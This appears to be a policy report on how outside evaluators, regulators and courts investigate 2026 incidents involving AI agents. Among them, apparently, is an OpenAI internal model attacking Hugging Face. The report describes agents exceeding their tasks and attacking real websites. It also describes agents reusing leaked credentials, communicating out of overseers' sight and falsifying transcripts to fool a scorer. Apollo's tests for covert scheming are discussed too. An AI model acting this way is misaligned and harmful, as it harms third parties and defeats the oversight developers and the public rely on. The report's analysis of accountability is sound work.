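| Engagement | Scope | Duration | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack | Six days on site | None, but about $400,000 in computing credits |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitoring pilot | OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents | Three weeks | None to METR |
| METR at Anthropic, incidents | Four incidents in cyber evaluations | Eight weeks, extendable | None |
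| METR at Anthropic, embedded | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | — | None |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, intended behaviour | — | From Anthropic |
| METR at OpenAI, November | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | — | None |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Four months | — |
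| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | — |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | — | — |

The terms on access and publication differ even more:

| Engagement | Models and records | Staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board; GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model | In-depth interviews with nine researchers | OpenAI could redact anything non-public |
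| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitoring pilot | Internal code and documentation | Some technical staff | Broad summary only; evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, incidents | Transcripts, including some from outside the incident period | Employees may share confidential information | — |
| METR at Anthropic, embedded | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can use | Anthropic encourages staff to talk freely | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
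| Faculty at Anthropic | More limited than METR's | — | More limited than METR's |
| METR at OpenAI, November | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one run | — | After redaction of confidential information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints and training data | Approved staff | Two reports; redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and results | Approved researchers | No public results on internal-only models |
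| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models | — | Some findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes Anthropic's three tiers of arrangements with outside evaluators. First-tier evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and also get access similar to an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in this tier so far.

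Six METR employees have had Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems since mid-October. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The limit on privileged information could matter a great deal after an incident, because lawyers often direct a company's internal inquiry. At OpenAI, for example, outside lawyers retained CrowdStrike. If Anthropic's lawyers did the same after a future incident, the results might be privileged and METR might not be able to see them. The limit on customer data matters less for the incidents so far, which arose in evaluations and internal use, but it could prevent METR from investigating harm to a customer.

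Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The working arrangements are similar, but Anthropic chose METR and admitted it voluntarily, whereas a bank can't choose its examiner or end the examination when it likes. A closer equivalent would need audits required by law.

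### METR's investigation of the Anthropic incidents

As of late November 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings on Anthropic's four hacking incidents. METR's *Updates* page lists none, but this isn't conclusive because the page also omits METR's Hugging Face report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's November 5 publication on the pace of research at Anthropic was separate from its investigation of the hacking incidents.

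Anthropic announced the agreement on September 9, so if the eight weeks began then, they ended on November 4. The parties can extend the work only by mutual agreement, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it considers necessary. The delay could simply mean METR is being thorough. METR published its Hugging Face report only ten days after its last visit to OpenAI and had to leave out several important questions.

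Until METR reports, the diagnosis of biased reasoning and recklessness comes only from Anthropic. METR could test it by repeating some of Anthropic's experiments from different points in the transcripts, or by checking how Anthropic chose the cases it reported. Anthropic has kept and rerun the models, so METR may not face the obstacle it met at OpenAI. However, the announced terms mention transcripts and staff, not the right to run models, and it is unclear how far METR's later embedded access provides that right.

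Another METR review of Anthropic's work appeared in October, covering a chapter about misalignment in Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of that report. They started it under older terms, without the access Anthropic later offered. The review does not replace an investigation of the incidents.

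### Vetoes and redactions

Under those older terms, Anthropic could veto the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. But an unused veto can affect what the public learns, because readers can't tell how many reviews a developer has suppressed.

Suppose that reviewers wrongly approve an unsafe model 20% of the time. If a developer could commission three independent reviews in secret and publish only a favourable one, the chance that it would have at least one wrong approval to publish is

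1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

The error rate is invented, and there is no sign that Anthropic did this. The developer could also get much the same result by choosing evaluators likely to agree with it. Announcing each engagement before it starts would help, since readers would then notice if a report never appeared.

A redaction right is less drastic, but its effect depends on what the evaluators can say about the text removed. In the monitoring pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers can't judge how much the summary leaves out. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

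The terms of the August investigation were better. OpenAI could remove anything non-public, but METR could state whether the redactions affected its conclusions. METR writes that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public report, so METR paraphrased some of the others. Paraphrases are weaker evidence of motive than quotations because they include METR's interpretation, but METR marked each one so readers can see where they depend on its wording.

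The right to disclose redactions mattered much more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state this at the top of the report and list the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

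Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument for redacting evidence about how to speed up research. It applies less well to most incident evidence, because knowing why a model attacked a stranger's server rarely helps anyone train a more capable one. But some incident evidence, such as reward methods or the amount of reasoning an agent can use, does overlap with trade secrets.

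Redactions under METR's new embedded terms are supposed to be narrower. UA.News lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture among the permitted grounds for redaction. A company could probably justify removing an architectural detail from almost any incident report without affecting the report's conclusions. If Anthropic again removed most of the key evidence, METR could publicly disagree but could not publish the evidence.

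### Developers' fears about secrets

The developers have commercial reasons for wanting control, as well as a wish to avoid criticism. Anthropic and OpenAI both worried that outside findings could reveal trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. The companies also fear that evaluators might later take what they have learned to a competitor. But assessing a risk can require information that a company considers vital intellectual property.

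METR's security record gives some support to this concern. In 2026, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case, but a small nonprofit that holds secrets from several AI companies is still an attractive target.

A developer can reduce these risks without restricting what evaluators conclude. During the pilot, the researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the building, and had an escort on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These measures protect secrets while the evaluators are working and after they leave, and redaction protects secrets that might appear in a report. Neither is a reason to stop an evaluator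 from saying that something is missing from the report.

Security can also justify delaying publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI asked in September for time to fix findings before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a vulnerability that someone could exploit at once, but harder to justify for a finding about a model's motives or a decision by staff, where there may be nothing to patch.

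### Ways that independence can fail

The developer can influence an investigation before it begins by choosing its scope and dates. OpenAI set the period that METR and Redwood would examine in August. METR was under severe time pressure, so a narrow scope was sensible in some ways. But it also meant no outsider checked how OpenAI had handled its first warning signs in May.

Evaluators can also depend on AI developers for money. The consulting firm Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, and its AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

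A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture doesn't meet that standard. Faculty's staff may be honest, but a damaging report could cost Accenture, their parent company, far more than the evaluation fee. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding, access and reporting are still unsettled, and it has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

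METR takes no payment from the companies for this work, but it does accept free access and computing credits. The credits it used at OpenAI paid for the analysis and didn't add to METR's income, so they are not especially worrying. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that donations fund METR, and in August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

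METR still depends on the companies for future access. In a footnote to its August report, it writes that its work relies on good working relationships with them. While investigating, it was aware that its conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. That awareness affected "judgment calls" it made during drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and METR made changes in response. METR stands by its substantive conclusions.

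Few organisations are this candid about their incentives, and the admission makes METR's report more trustworthy. Readers still can't tell which passages would have been harsher if METR had not needed another invitation from OpenAI. That need is less likely to have softened the conclusions than the tone. METR contradicted OpenAI's public account of the agents' motives and revealed that hundreds of agents had taken part, which it would hardly have done if it had only wanted to please OpenAI.

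This dependence could grow as the same few organisations take on more roles. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports, tested its monitoring, measured the pace of its research and begun to investigate its incidents. Apollo Research has also worked with OpenAI for some time, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint studies of OpenAI's training against scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. Apollo will now assess whether OpenAI's training rewards such behaviour. Its experience will help it ask better questions, but may also make it harder for Apollo to criticise methods it has helped OpenAI study.

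A developer can also influence an investigation through its own staff, since investigators need employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI fired three safety employees before it announced its November agreements. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that the apparent reason was inappropriate sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be less willing to tell an evaluator anything they have not cleared first.

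### OpenAI's promise and its November agreements

On September 12, after Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under a voluntary White House accord.

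These agreements give outsiders some access they lacked in August. METR will be able to run checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and read transcripts from training, neither of which it could do for the internal research model. Within the agreed scope, METR will set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. If OpenAI had offered this kind of access after the Hugging Face attack, METR could have begun to examine where the behaviour came from.

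Apollo's assessment has the clearest structure. It will test four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developer.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

This follows the approach in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's specific safety claims. Readers will be able to see which claims held up and which Apollo could not assess. Any such approach can miss a problem that nobody has thought to make a claim about. For example, OpenAI would have been unlikely to make a claim in June about agents leaving notes for each other on a package server.

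METR's proposal for alignment assessments, published in October, was much broader. Evaluators would survey misalignment across a developer's models, including by analyzing internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, to work out the worst outcomes the developer's agents could plausibly cause. Ideally, they would have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code and simulation tools, as an employee studying similar questions would normally have. METR also asked developers more generally to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to let evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access.

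OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its agreement with METR is less extensive than this proposal. The agreement's first phase covers only one training run, so it can't show whether a behaviour is common across OpenAI's models. A problem could begin in a smaller run, or appear only when thousands of agents share a server. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, in which METR would examine OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not settled the scope.

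The four assessments also don't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out. This is a serious omission, because studying only the model or the monitor would not explain a decision like the one in June to let the suspicious run continue.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes her saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". Access to Slack is particularly important for incidents, because internal messages are the most likely place to find out why news of the agents' message board took so long to reach the leaders responsible for incident response.

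The rules also restrict Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. That could easily deter someone who wants to report a manager's mistake. Apollo can't publish information from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

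Under the present rule, OpenAI can keep a true and important statement out of the report by refusing to confirm it, if Apollo can't find other evidence for it. There is a reasonable argument for some rule of this kind, because an employee may be wrong or know only part of what happened, and the developer should be able to correct errors of fact. But an evaluator could allow for such corrections by giving the developer a chance to respond and printing the reply.

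Transluce's terms have a similar weakness. It will examine OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks, but it can't publish results about internal-only models. If it found that the tests had missed a dangerous tendency in another unreleased model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, it might be able to tell only OpenAI.

Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and the main audience for its work will be OpenAI's own researchers. The work may be very useful for finding faults during training, but it is closer to technical assistance than to independent assessment. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire is said to have declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, although an interested buyer can still influence a company that has turned it down.

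Mother Jones criticises OpenAI for approving the members of many assessment teams and for setting different terms for each organisation. It argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on so much of what the assessors examine. (Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI denies the allegations.) The objection to team approval is strong, because a company could use that power to exclude its most effective critics. Setting different terms is less of a problem in itself, because studying a model's internals requires different tools from reviewing a set of tests.

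Mother Jones also cites METR's reliance on error-prone AI analysts as a reason to doubt that its August study was complete. This is a fair criticism of the findings, but it has little to do with independence, because even with full employee access, three people would not have had time to read 1,300 very long transcripts.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request formal statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the access is deep and covers the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims.

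OpenAI and its critics are partly talking about different things. OpenAI is describing how far the assessors can go into particular systems, where the agreements are a clear advance. The critics are asking whether evaluators can follow a question wherever it leads, as an employee can. The terms plainly fall short of that, so by that standard OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to withdraw quietly, though nobody outside the company can be sure of its intentions.

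### Evaluators as parties to an incident

An outside evaluator may also help cause an incident. Anthropic did not name the partner that built the evaluations behind its four hacking incidents, but ITPro reported that misconfigurations at the testing firm Irregular led to incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to that report.

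OpenAI (2026) says that Irregular told it about the problem on July 29. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but an error in the environment gave them access. In one test, a fictional target had the same name as a real website. The model exploited a basic weakness in the site, then found credentials and used them to operate it. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company after a similar name match. The repetition suggests that Irregular had no reliable check for whether its invented names were already in use.

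OpenAI's statement about the damage relies on Irregular, which had found no effect beyond the site's own data but had not finished its audit. Irregular has a stake in the audit's result because it built the environment and has to persuade clients to trust the next one. It also has evidence unavailable to any single developer, since several companies' models ran in the faulty environment. An investigator could compare how those models behaved when they reached a real target, to help separate the fault in the test from the faults in each model. Irregular is working on a paper about safe testing, but an outsider with access to its records could make a more convincing comparison.

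The UK AI Security Institute's incident was different because the institute had deliberately enabled internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt listed the networks they could attack and some systems that were off limits, but didn't specify what they could do on the open internet. The institute considers this omission a possible cause of the incident.

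Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 36%. This is valuable evidence about the model's propensity, because the runs started from the beginning and used the real internet. The 21% isn't directly comparable with the 82% from Anthropic's replications, which used a simulated internet and counted only severe harm. But the institute's runs at least show that this model's behaviour in the earlier incident was not a one-off.

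GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the 19 unsanctioned events the institute identified. In one, it reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. OpenAI's records would show its model finding and using the token, but probably not why the other agent had left it there. The institute ran both models, so it was best placed to explain how one agent had helped the other.

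The institute detected unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the activity within about an hour. It informed OpenAI six days later, on August 3, and published its account the next day. It may have needed those six days to work out what had happened, but outsiders would want to ask it the same questions about the delay that they would ask a developer.

Anthropic and the institute published separate investigations of the Mythos 5 runs on October 23. This is better than having one party explain the event alone, because each can correct the other, but neither is neutral. Anthropic has an interest in emphasising the open internet connection and the unclear instructions, and the institute in emphasising the model's tendency to ignore limits, though both explanations can be true.

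The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. Anthropic now requires partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and OpenAI said it would review its rules on isolation, credentials, monitoring, stopping tests and reporting incidents. These changes should make accidents less common, but when one happens, investigators will still need evidence from the testing organisation. To find out why all four of Anthropic's evaluations had an open route to the internet, METR will need access to the partner's configuration records and the people who set up the tests, as well as what Anthropic can provide.

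## Investigations by regulators, courts and legislatures

METR saw only what OpenAI agreed to show it, but governments can demand evidence without a developer's consent. Several began to do so within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. These demands have produced little so far. If California's account is right, by November 2026 its attorney general had received much less evidence about the attack than OpenAI gave METR voluntarily in August.

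### Letters and subpoenas

Members of Congress began with letters, which recipients are not required to answer. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 51 House Democrats signed two letters in August. In the letter to OpenAI, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they complained that the company had not released the relevant logs and called for hearings.

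OpenAI replied on August 31, mainly by pointing to material that it, METR and others had already published. Two days later Greg Casar (2026) sent back a list of what was still missing. OpenAI had not told him how often its models had reached the internet without authorisation, what happened to the credentials and data they took, or whether it had shared information with law enforcement. It had also not released the agents' task prompt, which would be easy to publish. The prompt is important because the finding that agents knew they were exceeding their task depends partly on its wording, and readers have only descriptions of it.

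Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked whether OpenAI had refused the investigators any information. METR can't fully answer this, because it knows what it requested and didn't get, but not what OpenAI had and never mentioned. Blumenthal's letter of September 9 cites researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew about this by June and cut off access. If so, some of its staff knew that agents were communicating outside the company's network before the period that METR was allowed to examine. OpenAI's employees could settle the matter quickly by testifying under oath, since they would risk prosecution if they lied.

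As chair of a Senate subcommittee, Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions and supply records of how it handles misbehaving agents, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. He also held a hearing on September 30, at which METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

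The states have used stronger tools. On August 3, 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI keep every record of the attack. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reports that the demand also covers earlier break-ins by OpenAI's agents and any notes an agent had left for future versions of itself. The coalition also asked OpenAI to protect employees who report harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

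American companies generally have to keep relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. A preservation letter isn't a court order, but a letter from 15 attorneys general makes it hard for a company to claim it didn't expect to be sued. If the company destroys evidence anyway, a court can penalise it and, in serious cases, let the jury assume that the lost material would have hurt the company's case. Such a letter costs almost nothing to send, and it protects evidence that nobody yet knows how to use.

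A subpoena requires a company to hand over material. Alabama issued one on August 24 for all potentially relevant documents and data, to find out whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California served its own in September. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state complains that it got little more than blog posts, other material that was already public, and a few dozen partly redacted messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

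A company that considers a subpoena too broad can object, and the two sides may then negotiate for months. The state can ask a judge to order compliance, and the judge can punish a refusal as contempt. So a subpoena is eventually much stronger than a letter, but often not in the first few weeks, when memories are fresh and the developer is still rebuilding the systems involved.

### California's suit

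California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on November 16. The complaint alleges that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tests its models, and that the testing is a public nuisance. California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay penalties. No court has ruled on the claims.

In its case against OpenAI, California says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state, this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. If that is right, official pressure has revealed information that four months of voluntary disclosure had not.

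Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the others sound like attacks too, but it is not clear what they were. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that opened a forbidden website might count as a loss of control. The state says it has asked OpenAI detailed questions about the cases and received no answers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Until someone publishes a description of each case, the figure shows that the problem recurred but gives little indication of how serious it was.

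The penalties sound small. California asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 cases counted as one violation, the two OpenAI companies would owe

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is about the value of the computing credits METR used in six days. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people who saw a misleading statement, and the total would then be far larger. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, would also matter much more to the company than $400,000.

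The California Attorney General's suit could reveal things that METR's investigation was not meant to cover. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment. To prove this, the state will want internal messages from May and June and testimony from the staff who let a suspicious run continue on June 27. Those people's decisions are the largest gap in the published accounts. Dated messages would also show who knew what, and when. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it, but OpenAI's own chronology is more complicated, with an alert inside the company on July 19 and a match of stolen credentials on July 20.

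A court has much less reason to ask why the agents behaved as they did. At a panel in Washington in October, the former Federal Trade Commission official Aaron Rieke said that lawyers "aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company". Keith (2026), in *Panel*, lists what a negligence claim generally requires: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. A plaintiff could prove all four without establishing whether the agents were trying to get the answers or to fool the scorer. If California wins, its case might therefore explain OpenAI's failures of supervision very well but explain almost nothing about how the behaviour arose in training.

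Evidence also exists outside OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. Australia's parliament is separately investigating access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It may struggle to compel witnesses from a company in San Francisco, but it can question the officials who run the portal, and their logs should show what the agents read. Those logs would be a useful check on OpenAI's records, as Hugging Face's were in July.

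A few days before California filed, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to suspend further AI development. A suspension wouldn't by itself give anyone access to the evidence.

### Logs, retired models and weights as evidence

Lawsuits over chatbots have gone further than the incident cases in treating a model's output as evidence. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, according to WTOP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025). Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025) reports that they accuse the company of putting profit ahead of safety when it launched GPT-4o.

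The family found the conversations on his phone, so they didn't need a court to get them. OpenAI later gave the court fuller transcripts under seal, arguing that the family had quoted selectively. Both sides can therefore argue from the same record, but the public can read only what one side or the other has disclosed.

A plaintiff who has no copy of the relevant records can seek them through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other. In The New York Times' copyright suit, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The judge later ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. No outside evaluator has obtained data on that scale.

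The weights are a harder case. OpenAI has since removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the Raines' lawyers can't try the same conversation in the app. California's discovery rules let a party ask to inspect, copy, test or sample electronically stored information. Weights are stored electronically, and testing them would mean running the model. If given access, the lawyers could replay the conversation repeatedly on the exact version involved, with and without a particular safeguard, and count how often it gave a harmful reply. OpenAI might want the same test if it expected the model to recommend professional help in most of the runs.

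No court appears to have ruled in the Raine case that OpenAI must keep or run the weights as evidence. The demand for "data" in the states' letter of August 3 probably covers the weights of the internal research model, but a lawyer could argue that it doesn't. Naming every checkpoint would make that harder to argue, and the weights would be far more useful if the states also demanded that the matching software, prompts and settings be kept.

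Courts already have ways to handle dangerous or valuable secrets. In patent cases, for example, experts often inspect source code on a computer without a network connection, under an order that forbids them to disclose it. Running a large model takes far more hardware than inspecting source code, and few attorneys general have suitable machines or people who know how to use them. The sensible arrangement would be for the developer to run the tests on its own isolated machines while an expert for the other side chooses the transcripts and watches. A judge could order this without deciding whether the model should ever return to ordinary use.

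Time is a bigger problem, because civil cases commonly take years, and many settle before trial, which can leave the evidence permanently sealed. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states besides California are suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot. British Columbia has also sued over a mass shooting, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Florida's suit, filed in June, names Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reports. With so many cases against one company, some will likely reach trial, where witnesses testify in public.

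### Laws that require reports

A subpoena helps only if the authorities know that there is something to ask about. Reporting laws are supposed to tell them.

| Law | What has to be reported | Deadline | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | Postponed in practice to December 2027 or August 2028 |
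| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Applies |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Applies |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents, on broadly Californian lines | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act has the most useful rule for investigators. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must investigate a serious incident after reporting it, but must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes without first telling the authorities. It does not have to wait for their permission. A provider could still switch the system off at once and encrypt its weights, since neither changes the system. Retraining the model to remove the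 fault and keeping only the new version would break the rule if the provider had not told the authorities first.

Hardly anyone has to follow Article 73 of the EU AI Act yet. It applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus amendments, in force since July 2026, moved the duties on those systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, a research model that attacks a website during a test would probably not count as a high-risk system.

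The Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models are more relevant to the incidents of 2026, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Providers have had to track and report serious incidents since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can use this power when the provider's documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

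On paper, this is the strongest power any government has to run a model after an incident. But the Act generally excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The Commission could therefore probably insist on evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on the market, but might have no right to evaluate the internal research model, which did most of the damage but which OpenAI never released. The answer could depend on whether the two models share a large pretraining run, because the Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider builds from one such run as the same model. OpenAI hasn't said whether they do.

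California's SB 53 covers large developers' unreleased models too, but its narrow definition of a critical safety incident leaves a different gap. The definition includes loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, but agents did falsify transcripts to fool a scorer. Because ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception, a prosecutor could argue that the deception provision applies. OpenAI could reply that deceiving a scorer about a benchmark doesn't make a catastrophe materially more likely. The most serious known incident of its kind may therefore fall outside the law meant for such incidents.

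Shorter reporting deadlines would not have changed much in July, because the deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or can establish what happened, and most of OpenAI's delay came before that. A lower threshold for reporting would help more. If developers had to report every agent that deliberately left its sandbox, whether or not it hurt anyone, OpenAI would have had to report in May, and the authorities could have asked questions six weeks before the attack.

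An incident report also gives an investigator very little to examine. Under SB 53, the developer describes the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, which gets no general right to read transcripts or run the model. Illinois' SB 315 relies on audits instead. An auditor is unlikely to be present when an agent escapes, but could check beforehand whether the developer keeps its logs long enough and whether on-call staff have the authority to stop a run.

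### Federal promises and federal bills

The federal government has so far relied mostly on persuasion. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September calls for internal controls and outside auditors but is not binding. President Trump has called it "morally binding", to which Blumenthal replied at Hawley's hearing that companies could choose to stop being morally bound.

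A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The FTC can legally compel companies to provide documents and testimony, and it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Because it is investigating several companies, it could compare how each handled the same kind of warning, which none of the voluntary evaluators can easily do. The FTC has published no findings, and its investigations usually stay confidential until it closes them or brings a case.

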